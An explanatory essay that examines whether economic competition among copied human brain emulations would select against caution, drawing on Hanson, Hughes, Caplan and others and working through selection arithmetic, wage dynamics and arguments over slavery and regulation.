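# Would competition among copied human minds select against caution?

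## Copied minds, competition and what counts as caution

A whole brain emulation is hypothetical software that would reproduce a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload", and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". Like other software, an emulation would be easy to copy. Employers and investors would presumably pay for more copies of some people than of others, so after many rounds of copying the population might have a quite different mix of temperaments from the people originally scanned. The question is whether caution would become rarer. No human emulation exists, so any answer has to rest on economic and evolutionary theory, on data about living people, or on comparison with other things that multiply and compete.

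*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a way to copy a mind that requires little understanding of the mind as a whole. Researchers would need a good enough model of how small units of brain tissue (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) respond to their inputs. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of each unit, and run the total model on a computer. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program works. Builders with so little understanding could make only a few crude tweaks to a mind's temperament, so to get a bolder or more careful workforce they would have to choose whom to scan and whom to copy.

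An emulation also differs from a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that matches the outputs by other means a simulation, and give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This distinction matters for caution because people need caution most in situations they have never met, where an imitation is least reliable.

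The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* and Maximilian Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, both put human brain emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, while the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses was about one cubic millimetre. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a map of every neuron in the male fly's brain, in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

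The fly work also shows that a working model can leave out much of what makes an individual. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports on Eon Systems, whose brain model is based on a simulation that Philip Shiu and others published in 2024. As Mineault explains, that simulation gave every neuron the same electrical settings and calculated the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and one constant for the whole brain. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a model reproduces an animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The combination makes no biological sense, but the virtual fly walked very realistically.

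Learning is a further gap. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with the help of an AI model, points out that most existing demonstrations hold the connections between neurons fixed, so the brain model cannot form memories or adapt. The memo suggests that if researchers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the result might be a recognisable person with an altered personality, similar to the effect of long-term drug use. Everything below assumes that researchers get those rules right.

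### How copying differs from having children

A human child takes about two decades to raise, then needs training for a trade, and resembles either parent only in part. In Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), a copy of an emulation starts with exactly the same memories and mental habits, and the two diverge only as their experiences do. The copy can start work at once. An employer could train one emulation for a job and then copy it a million times, which spreads the cost of the training over a million workers.

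The population of emulations could grow as fast as factories can make hardware, if someone pays for it. Values would also pass from "parent" to "child" far more reliably than they do in human families, where children pick up ideas from other people too. Hanson concludes that natural selection on values could matter a great deal among emulations, though he thinks it is too slow to matter much among humans in a fast-changing world.

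A lineage is an emulation together with all the copies that descend from it. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He calls a copy that an emulation makes for a short task a spur. The task often takes about an hour as the copy experiences it, and the spur ends or retires when the task is done. In the economy Hanson describes, spurs do most of the work.

Copies would be cheap only if the hardware were cheap. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 Nvidia H100-class data-centre chips, mainly because memory has to hold the state of every synapse. It projects that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulated people. These figures are rough, and hardware gets cheaper. But a population explosion among emulations would require both a first successful scan and a further advance that lowers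 the cost of running a mind.

### Caution in place of settled answers

A society of copies would face moral questions that no existing tradition has had to settle. These include which copies should answer for a crime that one of them commits, whether ending a spur kills someone or only makes a person lose an hour, and how many votes a clan should have. Writers already disagree about votes. The essay *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, proposes giving all the copies of one person a single vote to divide between them. Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by the speed at which a mind runs is more feasible.

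One response is to look for people to scan who do not claim to know the answers. They would act modestly, go slowly, and avoid irreversible steps, so that a later, better informed generation could still choose differently. Their emulations would start out with the same temperament. The hope tested here depends on both an argument about moral uncertainty and a claim about copying, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

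In an interview with Robert Wiblin, excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that taking moral uncertainty seriously gives people reason to do research in moral philosophy and to keep humanity's options open. Keeping options open is a reason not to let humanity die out in the next few centuries. It also supports a period he calls the long reflection, which he thinks society should try to reach for the sake of what comes after it. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same name in *The Precipice*. In the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord says humanity should first secure its long-term potential against catastrophe and only then take its time deciding what it wants.

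Keeping options open can be worth something even to a person with no moral theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a step is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and that nobody can undo it. Taking the step today is worth zero on average. Waiting until it is clear whether the step is right, and taking it only if it is, is worth 5 on average, minus whatever is lost through the delay. If people can easily undo the step, most of the advantage of waiting disappears, because they can try it and reverse it if it turns out to be wrong.

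The calculation depends on an answer eventually arriving and on nobody else taking the step in the meantime. Ord's order of events would partly meet the second condition, because it places reflection after the danger has passed. Emulations competing for work and hardware would have no such guarantee, because they would have to reflect while their rivals acted.

Writers have expressed other hopes for emulation. According to IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon argue that if emulations arrive before artificial general intelligence, they might improve the odds that its arrival goes well for humanity. The 2026 memo mentions that emulations might take part in a long reflection, or serve as a reference for what humans value, but sets this aside as a longer-term matter. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), which deals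 partly with computer security, tentatively favours developing the technology in the open, provided the machines running emulations can be kept secure. Even a cautious emulation needs that security, because its caution gives it little protection against someone who steals a copy and runs it elsewhere.

*3. Uploading* makes the most direct objection to trusting emulations. It argues that a faithful copy of a human keeps human self-interest, and that having human desires is different from caring about other people's. Uploads would therefore be at odds with one another as humans are, and they would compete with advantages that no human has had. This is a strong argument against believing that emulations would be good simply because they were human, but a weaker one against the more modest hope that some of them would be careful, since plenty of self-interested people are. It does count against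 expecting any form of care that requires a sacrifice from the careful person, so different kinds of caution need to be distinguished.

### Three kinds of caution

**Copying reluctance** is unwillingness to be copied or to have one's copies deleted. It may take the form of a fear of death, a distaste for meeting oneself, or a conviction that it is wrong to create a person for an hour's work. Hanson expects that, under competition, emulations who are "overly shy about copying" would come to hold a smaller share of both the population and its wealth. He also expects that those who copy themselves wildly because they like having copies around would be numerous for a while and then fall behind, since copies that earn less than they cost use up the wealth needed to make more.

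**Prudence** is care with risks that fall on one's own lineage. From the outside it can look very unlike caution, because a person can be prudent about the lineage and untroubled by the loss of almost any member of it. Hanson imagines an opportunity in which a copy might earn a fortune but will more probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of returning 40. A lineage that sends out a hundred copies on independent ventures spends 100 and gets back 200 on average, with about a 0.6% chance that every copy fails. This is a sound investment for the lineage, but on average 95 of the copies end, and an emulation with strong copying reluctance would refuse to take part.

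The scheme is safe because the ventures are independent. If all hundred depended on the same event, the lineage would face a 95% chance of losing its entire stake. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that evolution should produce values roughly logarithmic in the returns to short, independent periods. An emulation with such values would dislike losing half its wealth as much as it would like doubling it, and would never stake everything on one bet. On this account, competition reduces the fear of losing a copy but not the fear of ruin.

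**Option-preserving restraint** means declining to take irreversible steps while unsure what is right, even to one's own disadvantage. The hope described above relies on this kind of caution. Suppose a client offers a lineage a profitable contract on condition that it permanently removes from its copies any dislike of the work. A restrained lineage might refuse until it understood whether the change would wrong them. It would lose the contract, and much of any benefit would go to others, such as copies that nobody has made yet or a society that keeps a choice open. Prudence ordinarily benefits the lineage that exercises it, but this kind of restraint may never do so.

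The arguments about competition apply differently to the three kinds of caution, and a conclusion about one may not hold for the others. Hanson's reasoning bears most directly on copying reluctance. So does the work of Carl Shulman, who expects groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims to do well, and that of the economist Bryan Caplan, who is concerned with obedience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what becomes of activities that are worthwhile in themselves but earn nothing, a question closer to option-preserving restraint. Those who expect caution to be an advantage mostly mean prudence.

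### The arithmetic of selection

Selection is a change in a population caused by some types multiplying faster than others. In the simplest case, there are two types of emulation, bold and cautious, and the bold type has an advantage *s*. In each round of copying, the bold type multiplies by (1 + *s*) times the factor by which the cautious type multiplies. The odds are the number of bold emulations divided by the number of cautious ones. Each round multiplies the odds by (1 + *s*), so after *n* rounds they equal the starting odds times (1 + *s*)ⁿ.

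If the bold start as 1% of the population, their odds are 1 to 99. To reach 99%, those odds must rise to 99 to 1, an increase by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of rounds this takes is the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of (1 + *s*), which is about 924 rounds with an advantage of 1% and about 97 with an advantage of 10%.

| Copying advantage of the bold type (*s*) | Rounds from 1% to 50% of the population | Rounds from 1% to 99% |
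|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| 5% | 95 | 189 |
| 10% | 49 | 97 |
| 100% | 7 | 14 |

The change is slow at first and then quick. With a 10% advantage, the bold make up only about 6% of the population after twenty rounds, but three quarters after sixty. Somebody watching the early rounds could easily conclude that little was changing.

A small difference in willingness to be copied can produce a 10% advantage. Suppose every emulation receives ten offers per round from people who will pay for a copy of it. A bold emulation accepts all ten and becomes eleven emulations by the end of the round. A reluctant one refuses one offer and becomes ten, so the bold one ends the round with 10% more. If every copy earns enough to cover its costs and also receives ten offers per round, refusing one offer in ten reduces the reluctant type from 99% of the population to about 1% in 97 rounds.

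The share of cautious emulations can fall without any individual changing its mind. Every cautious emulation can stay exactly as cautious as the person who was scanned, and so can its copies. This distinguishes selection from value drift, in which one mind or lineage comes to hold different values through experience, ageing or modification. The number of cautious emulations can even grow while their share falls. If it doubles every round while the number of bold ones grows by a factor of 2.2, then after ten rounds there are 1,024 times as many cautious emulations as at the start, but their share has fallen from 99% to a little over 97%. Hanson similarly tells readers who would not want to be copied much that their descendants might be rich but would make up a declining fraction of the whole.

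The formula takes *s* as given, and *s* can be positive or negative. If careful lineages avoid disasters that destroy bold ones, the careful have the advantage over enough rounds, and the formula predicts that the bold will disappear. It also assumes that the advantage stays constant, that copies keep their type, and that nobody steps in to limit copying. The sign seems fairly clear for copying reluctance, because turning down copies lowers the rate of copying by definition, unless the copies would have lost money. For prudence, the sign depends on how often ruin occurs and how many copies it destroys at once. For option-preserving restraint, it depends on how much a lineage loses by declining opportunities and whether its rivals take them.

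## Hanson's case that copying makes values evolve quickly

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson explains why a difference in temperament might give some lineages a large copying advantage. His explanation concerns wages, but he starts with ordinary families. Drawing on the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, he argues that if children inherit values from their parents, then after enough generations people should hold whatever values favour the largest population their technology can sustain.

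People in rich countries have few children, which seems to contradict the argument. Hanson regards their low fertility as a temporary result of rapid change. Incomes have been rising for only about a dozen generations, which is too few for selection to catch up. He thinks that with more time, a small group that wanted very large families could come to dominate. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century.

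Copying would be fast enough for selection to catch up. Hanson thinks the main limits on selection would then be who would pay for copies and how hard others would try to stop the copying.

### How a few willing workers set the wage

Hanson's main example is an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having more people like herself around. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start without them. She might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

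If wages are well above the minimum, the copy could even start in debt for its hardware, repay the loan, and still be glad to exist. The lawyer may also enjoy the company of her copies, or resent the competition. Given all this, she has a minimum expected income at which she is willing to make a copy. She keeps making copies as long as the going wage is above that minimum, and each new copy pushes the wage down.

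Suppose clients spend 1 million a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and three emulated lawyers have minimum incomes of 100, 40 and 20 (all these numbers are invented). When the wage falls to 100, there is work for 10,000 lawyers, and the first of the three stops making copies. The second stops at 40, when there is work for 25,000. The third continues until the wage reaches 20 and there is work for 50,000. More than half of those 50,000 would be her copies even if nobody else left the trade, and many others probably would leave because the wage had fallen below their minimum.

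The average attitude to copying hardly matters in this example. The lowest minimum sets the wage, and a reluctant lawyer cannot keep it up by refusing copies, because a rival's copies take the work. Hanson's argument needs only a few willing emulations, as long as they cannot agree among themselves to keep wages high. The change could also be much faster than in the earlier arithmetic, where a type that refused one offer in ten took about a hundred rounds to become rare. Here a lineage whose minimum is too high stops growing while another continues to expand.

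Several things would slow the process. Workers learn most of a job from their colleagues, and an economy can absorb only so many newcomers at once. A large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades. Some clans might restrict their own copying to keep prices up, much as a software company charges more for a program than another copy costs to produce. This restraint would be profitable, but it would last only until another clan could do the same work.

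### From low wages to different values

Hanson describes two limits at which the population would stop growing faster than its wealth. It would reach a limit of values if almost no capable emulation thought copies were worth making at the going wage. It would reach a limit of subsistence if a further cut in living standards reduced productivity so much that copies could no longer earn enough to cover their costs. With typical human values, the population would reach the limit of values well before the limit of subsistence, because few people whose emulations would be productive would accept subsistence pay.

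Hanson expects the first limit to fail, because falling wages select for capable people who value life even when it is hard. Soon the dominant values would be those of the few most extreme original emulations, meaning the ones willing to work for the least pay. After that, change would slow and depend on how far people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

The fast stage therefore selects only among people already scanned, so the choice of the first volunteers matters. If scanning is expensive, or if hardware is so cheap that even the earliest emulations run very fast, Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. These copies would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. Someone cautious enough to wait until the technology was safe might find no work left.

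The first volunteers might be unusually bold, since in Hanson's later book the first scans destroy the brain. But they might also include many cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival. Hanson thinks legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains might be easier to get. These patients would have little to lose from a scan, so their presence would be weaker evidence of how they treat risk in general.

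Lenders would speed up the sorting. They want borrowers who will repay, and a capable emulation that accepts low pay and adapts to whatever work is available is likely to do so. Hanson expects lenders to look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Pliability may matter more for caution than willingness to accept low pay does. A person who firmly refuses some kinds of work is harder to employ than one whose preferences change with the job, so lenders have a financial reason to prefer the second.

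Hanson also considers deliberate changes to values. Experimenters could apply the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, starting again from an identical copy after each failure until something worked. He does not advocate this but expects that somebody would do it if it were effective. He suspects that people already vary enough to meet the demand without it.

Willingness to work cheaply is a different trait from lack of caution. Hanson explains in a footnote that he means wages per unit of output, so a fast worker can undercut a slow one and still earn as much per hour. A frugal, careful person who works quickly might do very well. But caution would lead some people to require a higher minimum income. An emulation that is unsure whether life at subsistence is worth living might want a margin of safety before creating somebody to live it. In the lawyer example, that doubt could account for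 the whole difference between a minimum of 40 and a minimum of 20, and it would be the same disadvantage in the market as any other reason for demanding higher pay.

### What the 1994 argument predicts for caution

Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever gives a lineage the greatest long-term return on its investments, including those in skills and even in leisure, if rested workers earn more. He therefore expects both reluctant and compulsive copiers to become less common. Emulations would give up "frills" that do not contribute enough to long-term productivity, though they would not become as poor as possible. Time spent considering whether a step is right would survive if it helped a lineage avoid expensive mistakes, but would count as a frill if the benefit went to others.

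Hanson's clearest prediction is that selection would favour people who do not see the end of a single copy as death. Many people would see it that way, and would refuse a venture that would probably bankrupt the copy. Others would compare it to being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since they were last copied. This attitude makes people take more risks with single copies, though not with the whole lineage.

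The prediction assumes that emulations can refuse to be copied. Otherwise, the lawyer's minimum income would not affect the outcome. Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), thinks a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves. If so, their owners' preferences would matter more than their own.

### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). He assumes that emulations are cheap and regulation is light, and applies standard results from physics, economics and the social sciences. He calls his conclusions "educated and often weak guesses" in the introduction and opening chapters.

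Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of renting hardware and its supporting services once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. The 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of those wages. Everyone would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and these clans would discriminate against less common ones.

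According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks that such a small number of people would supply all the variation in values the economy needs. A temperament found in 1% of able people would appear in about ten of the 1,000 clans if selection didn't affect it, so even a modest disadvantage could remove it entirely.

These workers would be poor, but they would live mostly in virtual reality, without hunger, illness or physical pain. They would have to work to pay for the computers that run them, and Hanson suggests perhaps 12 hours of work in each day as they experience it. A typical emulation would run at about a thousand times human speed, so if a human committee took a year to reach a decision, the emulation would experience the wait as a thousand years. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar but seem like several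 millennia to its inhabitants.

Hanson estimates that using spurs for short tasks cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the clan loses what each spur learns from its task. An emulation used to this practice would see the ending of a spur as a question about memory: "Do I want to remember this?" At any moment most emulations would be spurs, each copied from someone comfortable with making them.

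On these figures, a clan that refused to use spurs would spend two or three times as much on the same short task, in an economy where wages are at most a few times the cost of hardware. Competition would push the price of ordinary short tasks towards what spur-using clans can accept, so the reluctant clan would struggle to cover its costs. It might find other work, especially where learning on the job is valuable.

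In 1994 Hanson stressed unusual willingness to work for low pay, but *The Age of Em* puts more weight on unusual ability and compares typical emulations to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The emulations' minds would remain within or near the range of human variation. This makes the result less extreme than the 1994 essay suggests, though it still depends on a small group of originals.

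Both versions depend on strong demand for human-like labour. The book assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Rapid progress in AI since 2016 has made this assumption harder to defend. If machines can do the work more cheaply, there may be no labour market to select among emulations. Hanson does not appear to have given up the general picture. The topics of a later interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a return to a Malthusian world, in which population grows until most people live near subsistence.

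### Which traits amount to caution

Hanson discusses selection in his chapter on labour and the personal qualities of emulations in his chapter on efficiency. He infers some of these qualities from the traits that go with productivity among people today, and others from the circumstances of emulations, who would be older and poorer than people in rich countries now. The table sorts the traits that matter most here.

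| Trait | Hanson's reason | Bearing on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | Productive people tend to have these traits, and they increase with age | Favours careful, reliable work |
| Prefer peace to excitement | Most emulations are between 50 and a few centuries old in experience | Favours avoiding unnecessary risks |
| Oriented to the long term | Poverty brings back the values of farming societies | Favours prudence about the lineage |
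| Consistent at work | Employers want little variation among trained workers | Favours predictable behaviour |
| Centred on work | Wages are low and competition is strong | Leaves less time for reflection |
| Comfortable with spurs | Spurs reduce costs | Works against copying reluctance |
| Eager for status and influence | They resemble people who gain and keep power today | Discourages criticism of a superior's plans |
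| Quick to drop less productive practices | Competition eliminates them faster than it does now | Works against restraint that earns nothing |

The first four traits all support prudence, but none requires giving up a profitable opportunity because it might be wrong. A conscientious worker carefully completes even a task that a more doubtful worker would have refused to start. Hanson expects ambitious emulations to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less, so a worker with doubts might keep them private.

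The preference for consistency applies only to trained workers. Among trainees, Hanson expects employers to want results that vary widely, because they can make many copies of the best one. A clan might therefore send a hundred young copies through difficult and varied experiences and keep the most successful. Many copies would fail in the process, though the workers it produced would look steady.

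It is harder to tell whether low neuroticism, another trait on Hanson's list, would make people more or less cautious. A calm person may judge danger better than an anxious one, but may also worry too little about new dangers. Data about productivity in ordinary jobs cannot show which effect would matter more in an emulation economy, where the most serious risks might be new.

Backups would reduce the need for caution. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Many personal mistakes would then be easy to undo, so people could reasonably take more chances. He also suggests that others might revert a depressed or lovesick emulation to a version from before the trouble began, instead of curing it. An employer could presumably do the same to a worker who developed moral doubts that interfered with the employer's plans.

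Emulations would also behave carefully because somebody might be testing them. In Hanson's scenario, they agree to enter simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality while inside them, so an emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and be especially loyal and reliable. This might prevent much reckless or criminal behaviour. It would help less if the client or clan that designed the test wanted an irreversible step, since a loyal emulation would take it.

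Other parts of the scenario give whole groups reasons to be prudent. Clans are legally responsible for what their members do, so they regulate their members and protect the clan's reputation. Emulations have little fear of losing one copy but still fear the destruction that war brings. Hanson expects poverty to make war more likely and age to make it less likely. His emulations seem more prudent than most people today, far less reluctant to copy themselves, and no more likely to give up a gain to keep a moral question open.

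### Whether the emulations' own approval settles the matter

Hanson presents all this as a forecast. He told Gizmodo that he was describing likely outcomes, whether or not people now want them. In the book he also judges the result, fairly favourably. He writes that people usually judge distant futures by how warm and moral their inhabitants are, and that the emulations do well on that test. In his view they also do well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

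Part of Hanson's case is about memory. An emulation, or "em", near the end of a short task would usually remember plenty of recent leisure and a long history of success against the odds. It would also remember agreeing to the purpose it was made for. In the *Introduction*, Hanson concludes that to most ems "it seems good to be an em".

Hanson asks readers who dislike this future to consider it from the point of view of those living in it. He compares these readers to parents, who may disown children whose values differ enough from their own, but should first try hard to see things as the children do. The request is reasonable, since people in farming societies would have found much of modern life shocking, and few modern people would accept their disapproval as decisive.

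Yet the emulations' approval of their lives is weaker evidence than it seems, because copying selects for it. If the emulations that get copied are the ones that value a hard life, most of the population will say that a hard life is good, and those who found it unbearable and refused further copies will be a small minority. The majority may be right about their own lives. But a different selection process could have produced a different population that was equally content, so contentment does not show which population people ought to have created.

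Hanson writes that adaptive behaviour, which selection favours, could hurt life overall. For somebody who wants to keep options open, that possibility is a reason to avoid deciding early who makes up the population, even if its members would later be glad that nobody had waited.

### The debate with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes called the future described in the 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He and Hanson argued about the essay on a mailing list in 2006. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) contains the edited exchange and closing remarks from each side. A good part of it concerns whether Hanson is a libertarian, which he denies, and has little bearing on selection.

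Hughes's more important objection is that societies can decide what selection favours. He says employers already prefer people who work long hours, are perfectly loyal and never organise, and that laws restrain these employers. He suggests a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that produce loyalty, and a requirement that emulations spend at least 30% of their processing time on their own unpaid enrichment. He would also limit reproduction. Such laws would give every lineage some time for reflection, and rivals could no longer gain an advantage by giving it up.

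Hanson replies that he started by assuming light regulation because economists usually analyse the simplest case first and then add policies. He accepts that labour laws affect wages. But he says that keeping wages far above the cost of making an emulation would require population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today", because otherwise new copies would push wages down again. Preventing selection would also require severely limiting how many copies anyone could make of each individual.

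He is right that these are separate measures, as the lawyer example shows. If the legal minimum wage were 100, the lawyers whose minimum incomes are 100, 40 and 20 would all be willing to work, and the least demanding one could no longer undercut the others. But employers would still choose which lawyer to copy, and might choose the one who raised the fewest objections. So a wage floor could protect people who want a decent life but not people who want to proceed slowly.

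Hanson argues against such rules mainly because people could evade them. He imagines that an emulation costs $1 a year to run and that the law sets wages at $100 a year. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, but using 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies would presumably not complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer able to run emulations at reasonable cost, and no country could be allowed to offer a refuge from the rules.

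Hanson doubts that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. Hughes answers that new technology should make enforcement cheaper, as automatic speed detection does on roads, and that the public could then decide how much surveillance it wanted. But he agrees that the rules would need global governance. In his later book, Hanson adds that partial limits on reproduction can select for those best at avoiding them. A badly enforced limit might therefore favour John Smith over a more law-abiding competitor, and make the population less cautious than it would be with no limit.

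The two also disagree about people who do not yet exist. Hughes holds that only existing people have rights, so preventing copies wrongs nobody. Hanson thinks creating a life worth living is a moral good, and that preventing vast numbers of such lives must count against a policy, though it need not be decisive. Hughes connects this view with the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, much happier one. Hanson answers that the conclusion has never seemed repugnant to him.

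Anyone unsure who is right has a reason to start with fewer copies, because a society can relax a limit later but could reverse a population explosion only by ending people, slowing them down or supporting them at others' expense. If Hanson is right, delay also has a drawback, because the emulations that would have existed in the meantime never will.

In a comment published with the debate, the novelist David Brin accepts Hanson's logic as a starting point but questions the environment Hanson assumes. Brin compares it to the early sea, which was simple and where organisms succeeded by producing huge numbers of offspring. Life on land was more complex, and some animals succeeded there by devoting great effort to raising a few young. Brin suggests that the owners of the computers could tax rapid copying, or build a varied and somewhat dangerous world in which carefully raised minds do better.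 This would reverse the copying advantage without banning copies. But the owners would have to act together, because any of them could earn more by keeping a simple environment and filling it with cheap workers.

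## The case that obedient and self-sacrificing copies win

Hanson's emulated lawyer could decide for herself whether to make another copy, and his argument depended on the lowest wage she would accept. Bryan Caplan and Carl Shulman put more weight on compliance. Caplan expects the humans who own emulations to copy the most obedient minds they can find. Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that groups of copies whose members accept deletion would produce more than copies who want to survive. Caplan's mechanism depends on owners having power over emulations, but Shulman's could operate even if every emulation were legally free.

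### Owners who choose docile minds

Caplan criticised Hanson's *The Age of Em* in blog posts in 2016. Hanson predicts how emulations will behave from how people behave today, yet he expects a few hand-picked people to supply nearly all the copies. Caplan asks why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve without complaint. If they did, evidence about typical workers would be a poor guide to emulations.

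Caplan argues that most emulations would in effect be slaves. He expects that most humans would not see emulations as human or sympathize with them, so the law would not protect them. Humans would also decide, at first, which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, owners would follow their own interests and could enslave the copies.

Slave owners often rewarded slaves as well as punishing them, which Caplan (2016) explains by saying that owners didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone producing less than the 90th percentile would have to kill 90% of the slaves. Copying would remove most of this ignorance. An owner could put a few dozen copies of one emulation under life-or-death pressure, record what they achieved, and demand the same from all the other copies.

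Temperament would still matter to such an owner, because threats and punishments cost money. Caplan (2016) notes that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile. An owner of emulations could avoid that expense by copying somebody who was already docile. Caplan sees little reason for human control to weaken later, because treating emulations well would cost more as the economy grew, and workers bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a revolt.

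The premise about sympathy has the least support. Caplan expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in video games. His evidence is episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as people learn a human-looking figure is a machine. One reader replied that television fiction is extremely weak evidence, and doubted that people would be so harsh to a machine that could beg for its life. An emulation would also remember the scanned person's family and friends, some of whom might take its side.

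### Hanson's reply to Caplan

Hanson writes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he and Caplan both expect competition to select the most productive combination of people to scan, changes to their minds, and ways of training them. He denies that this combination would produce docile slaves. He searched the research on productivity for his book and found nothing to suggest that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

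Hanson also argues, in *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their emulations or have to be killed against their will. This makes slavery less likely at the beginning but offers little protection afterwards. The cryonics patients Hanson considered in 1994 could not bargain over their treatment. He accepts that attitudes might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job in which slaves were more efficient.

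The number of such jobs depends on the kind of work. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews research on the economics of slavery. Under full control, owners dictated what slaves did and enforced it with pain, as on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields. Owners who needed judgement or creativity usually gave slaves more discretion and let them keep some income. Debtors have more freedom than either group, and can choose their jobs and homes as long as they keep up the payments. Hanson expects most emulations to do complex jobs, where full control works badly, and thinks debt would give investors most of what they want.

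Hanson adds that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and he puts them at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. But Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of the review's statements are wrong and others contestable, and begins with the passage containing this figure.

Caplan answers that research on motivating workers mostly concerns people who can quit. Threats drive those workers away, but workers who cannot leave have to respond. His example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. Hanson had pointed to the low productivity of Soviet and Nazi forced labour, and Caplan replies that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. The scientists show that frightened people can do complex work, but we cannot tell from one case how much of their effort came from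 fear, or whether free scientists would have taken longer. They also weren't chosen for docility, so the example is better evidence that threats work than that competition would select obedient minds.

Hanson found no slave-market data on docility itself. Personality research groups docility with passivity, which tends to accompany neuroticism, agreeableness and less openness to new ideas. Of these, only agreeableness is associated with higher productivity in most jobs. Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would put docility ahead of other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. If they were, slaves would be a bad investment, and if owners prevented rebellions by choosing extremely docile people, they would lose initiative and careful thought. He concludes that free workers would have an advantage in both cases.

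Low wages are another reason slavery might not be profitable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote that enslaving someone is pointless unless a free worker's wage is well above the cost of food, housing and clothing. Serfdom had withered away in crowded Europe by 1300, but it grew in Russia in the 16th century, when new land became available and labour was scarce. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and free emulations earn $100, a slave owner gains up to $90 a year from each one. If competition pushes the wage close to $10, the owner gains almost nothing. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* calculated that if emulations earned 0.1% more than their upkeep, monitoring that cost 0.1% of upkeep would use up the whole surplus.

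By the same arithmetic, free workers with scruples do badly, a consequence Hanson does not discuss. Suppose a free emulation earns 100.1 for every 100 it costs to run, and turns down 1% of its paid work because the work might be wrong. Its income falls to about 99.1, so it cannot cover its costs without savings or another employer. Near-subsistence wages therefore weaken the motive for owning emulations, but still give both employers and workers a strong reason to prefer compliance.

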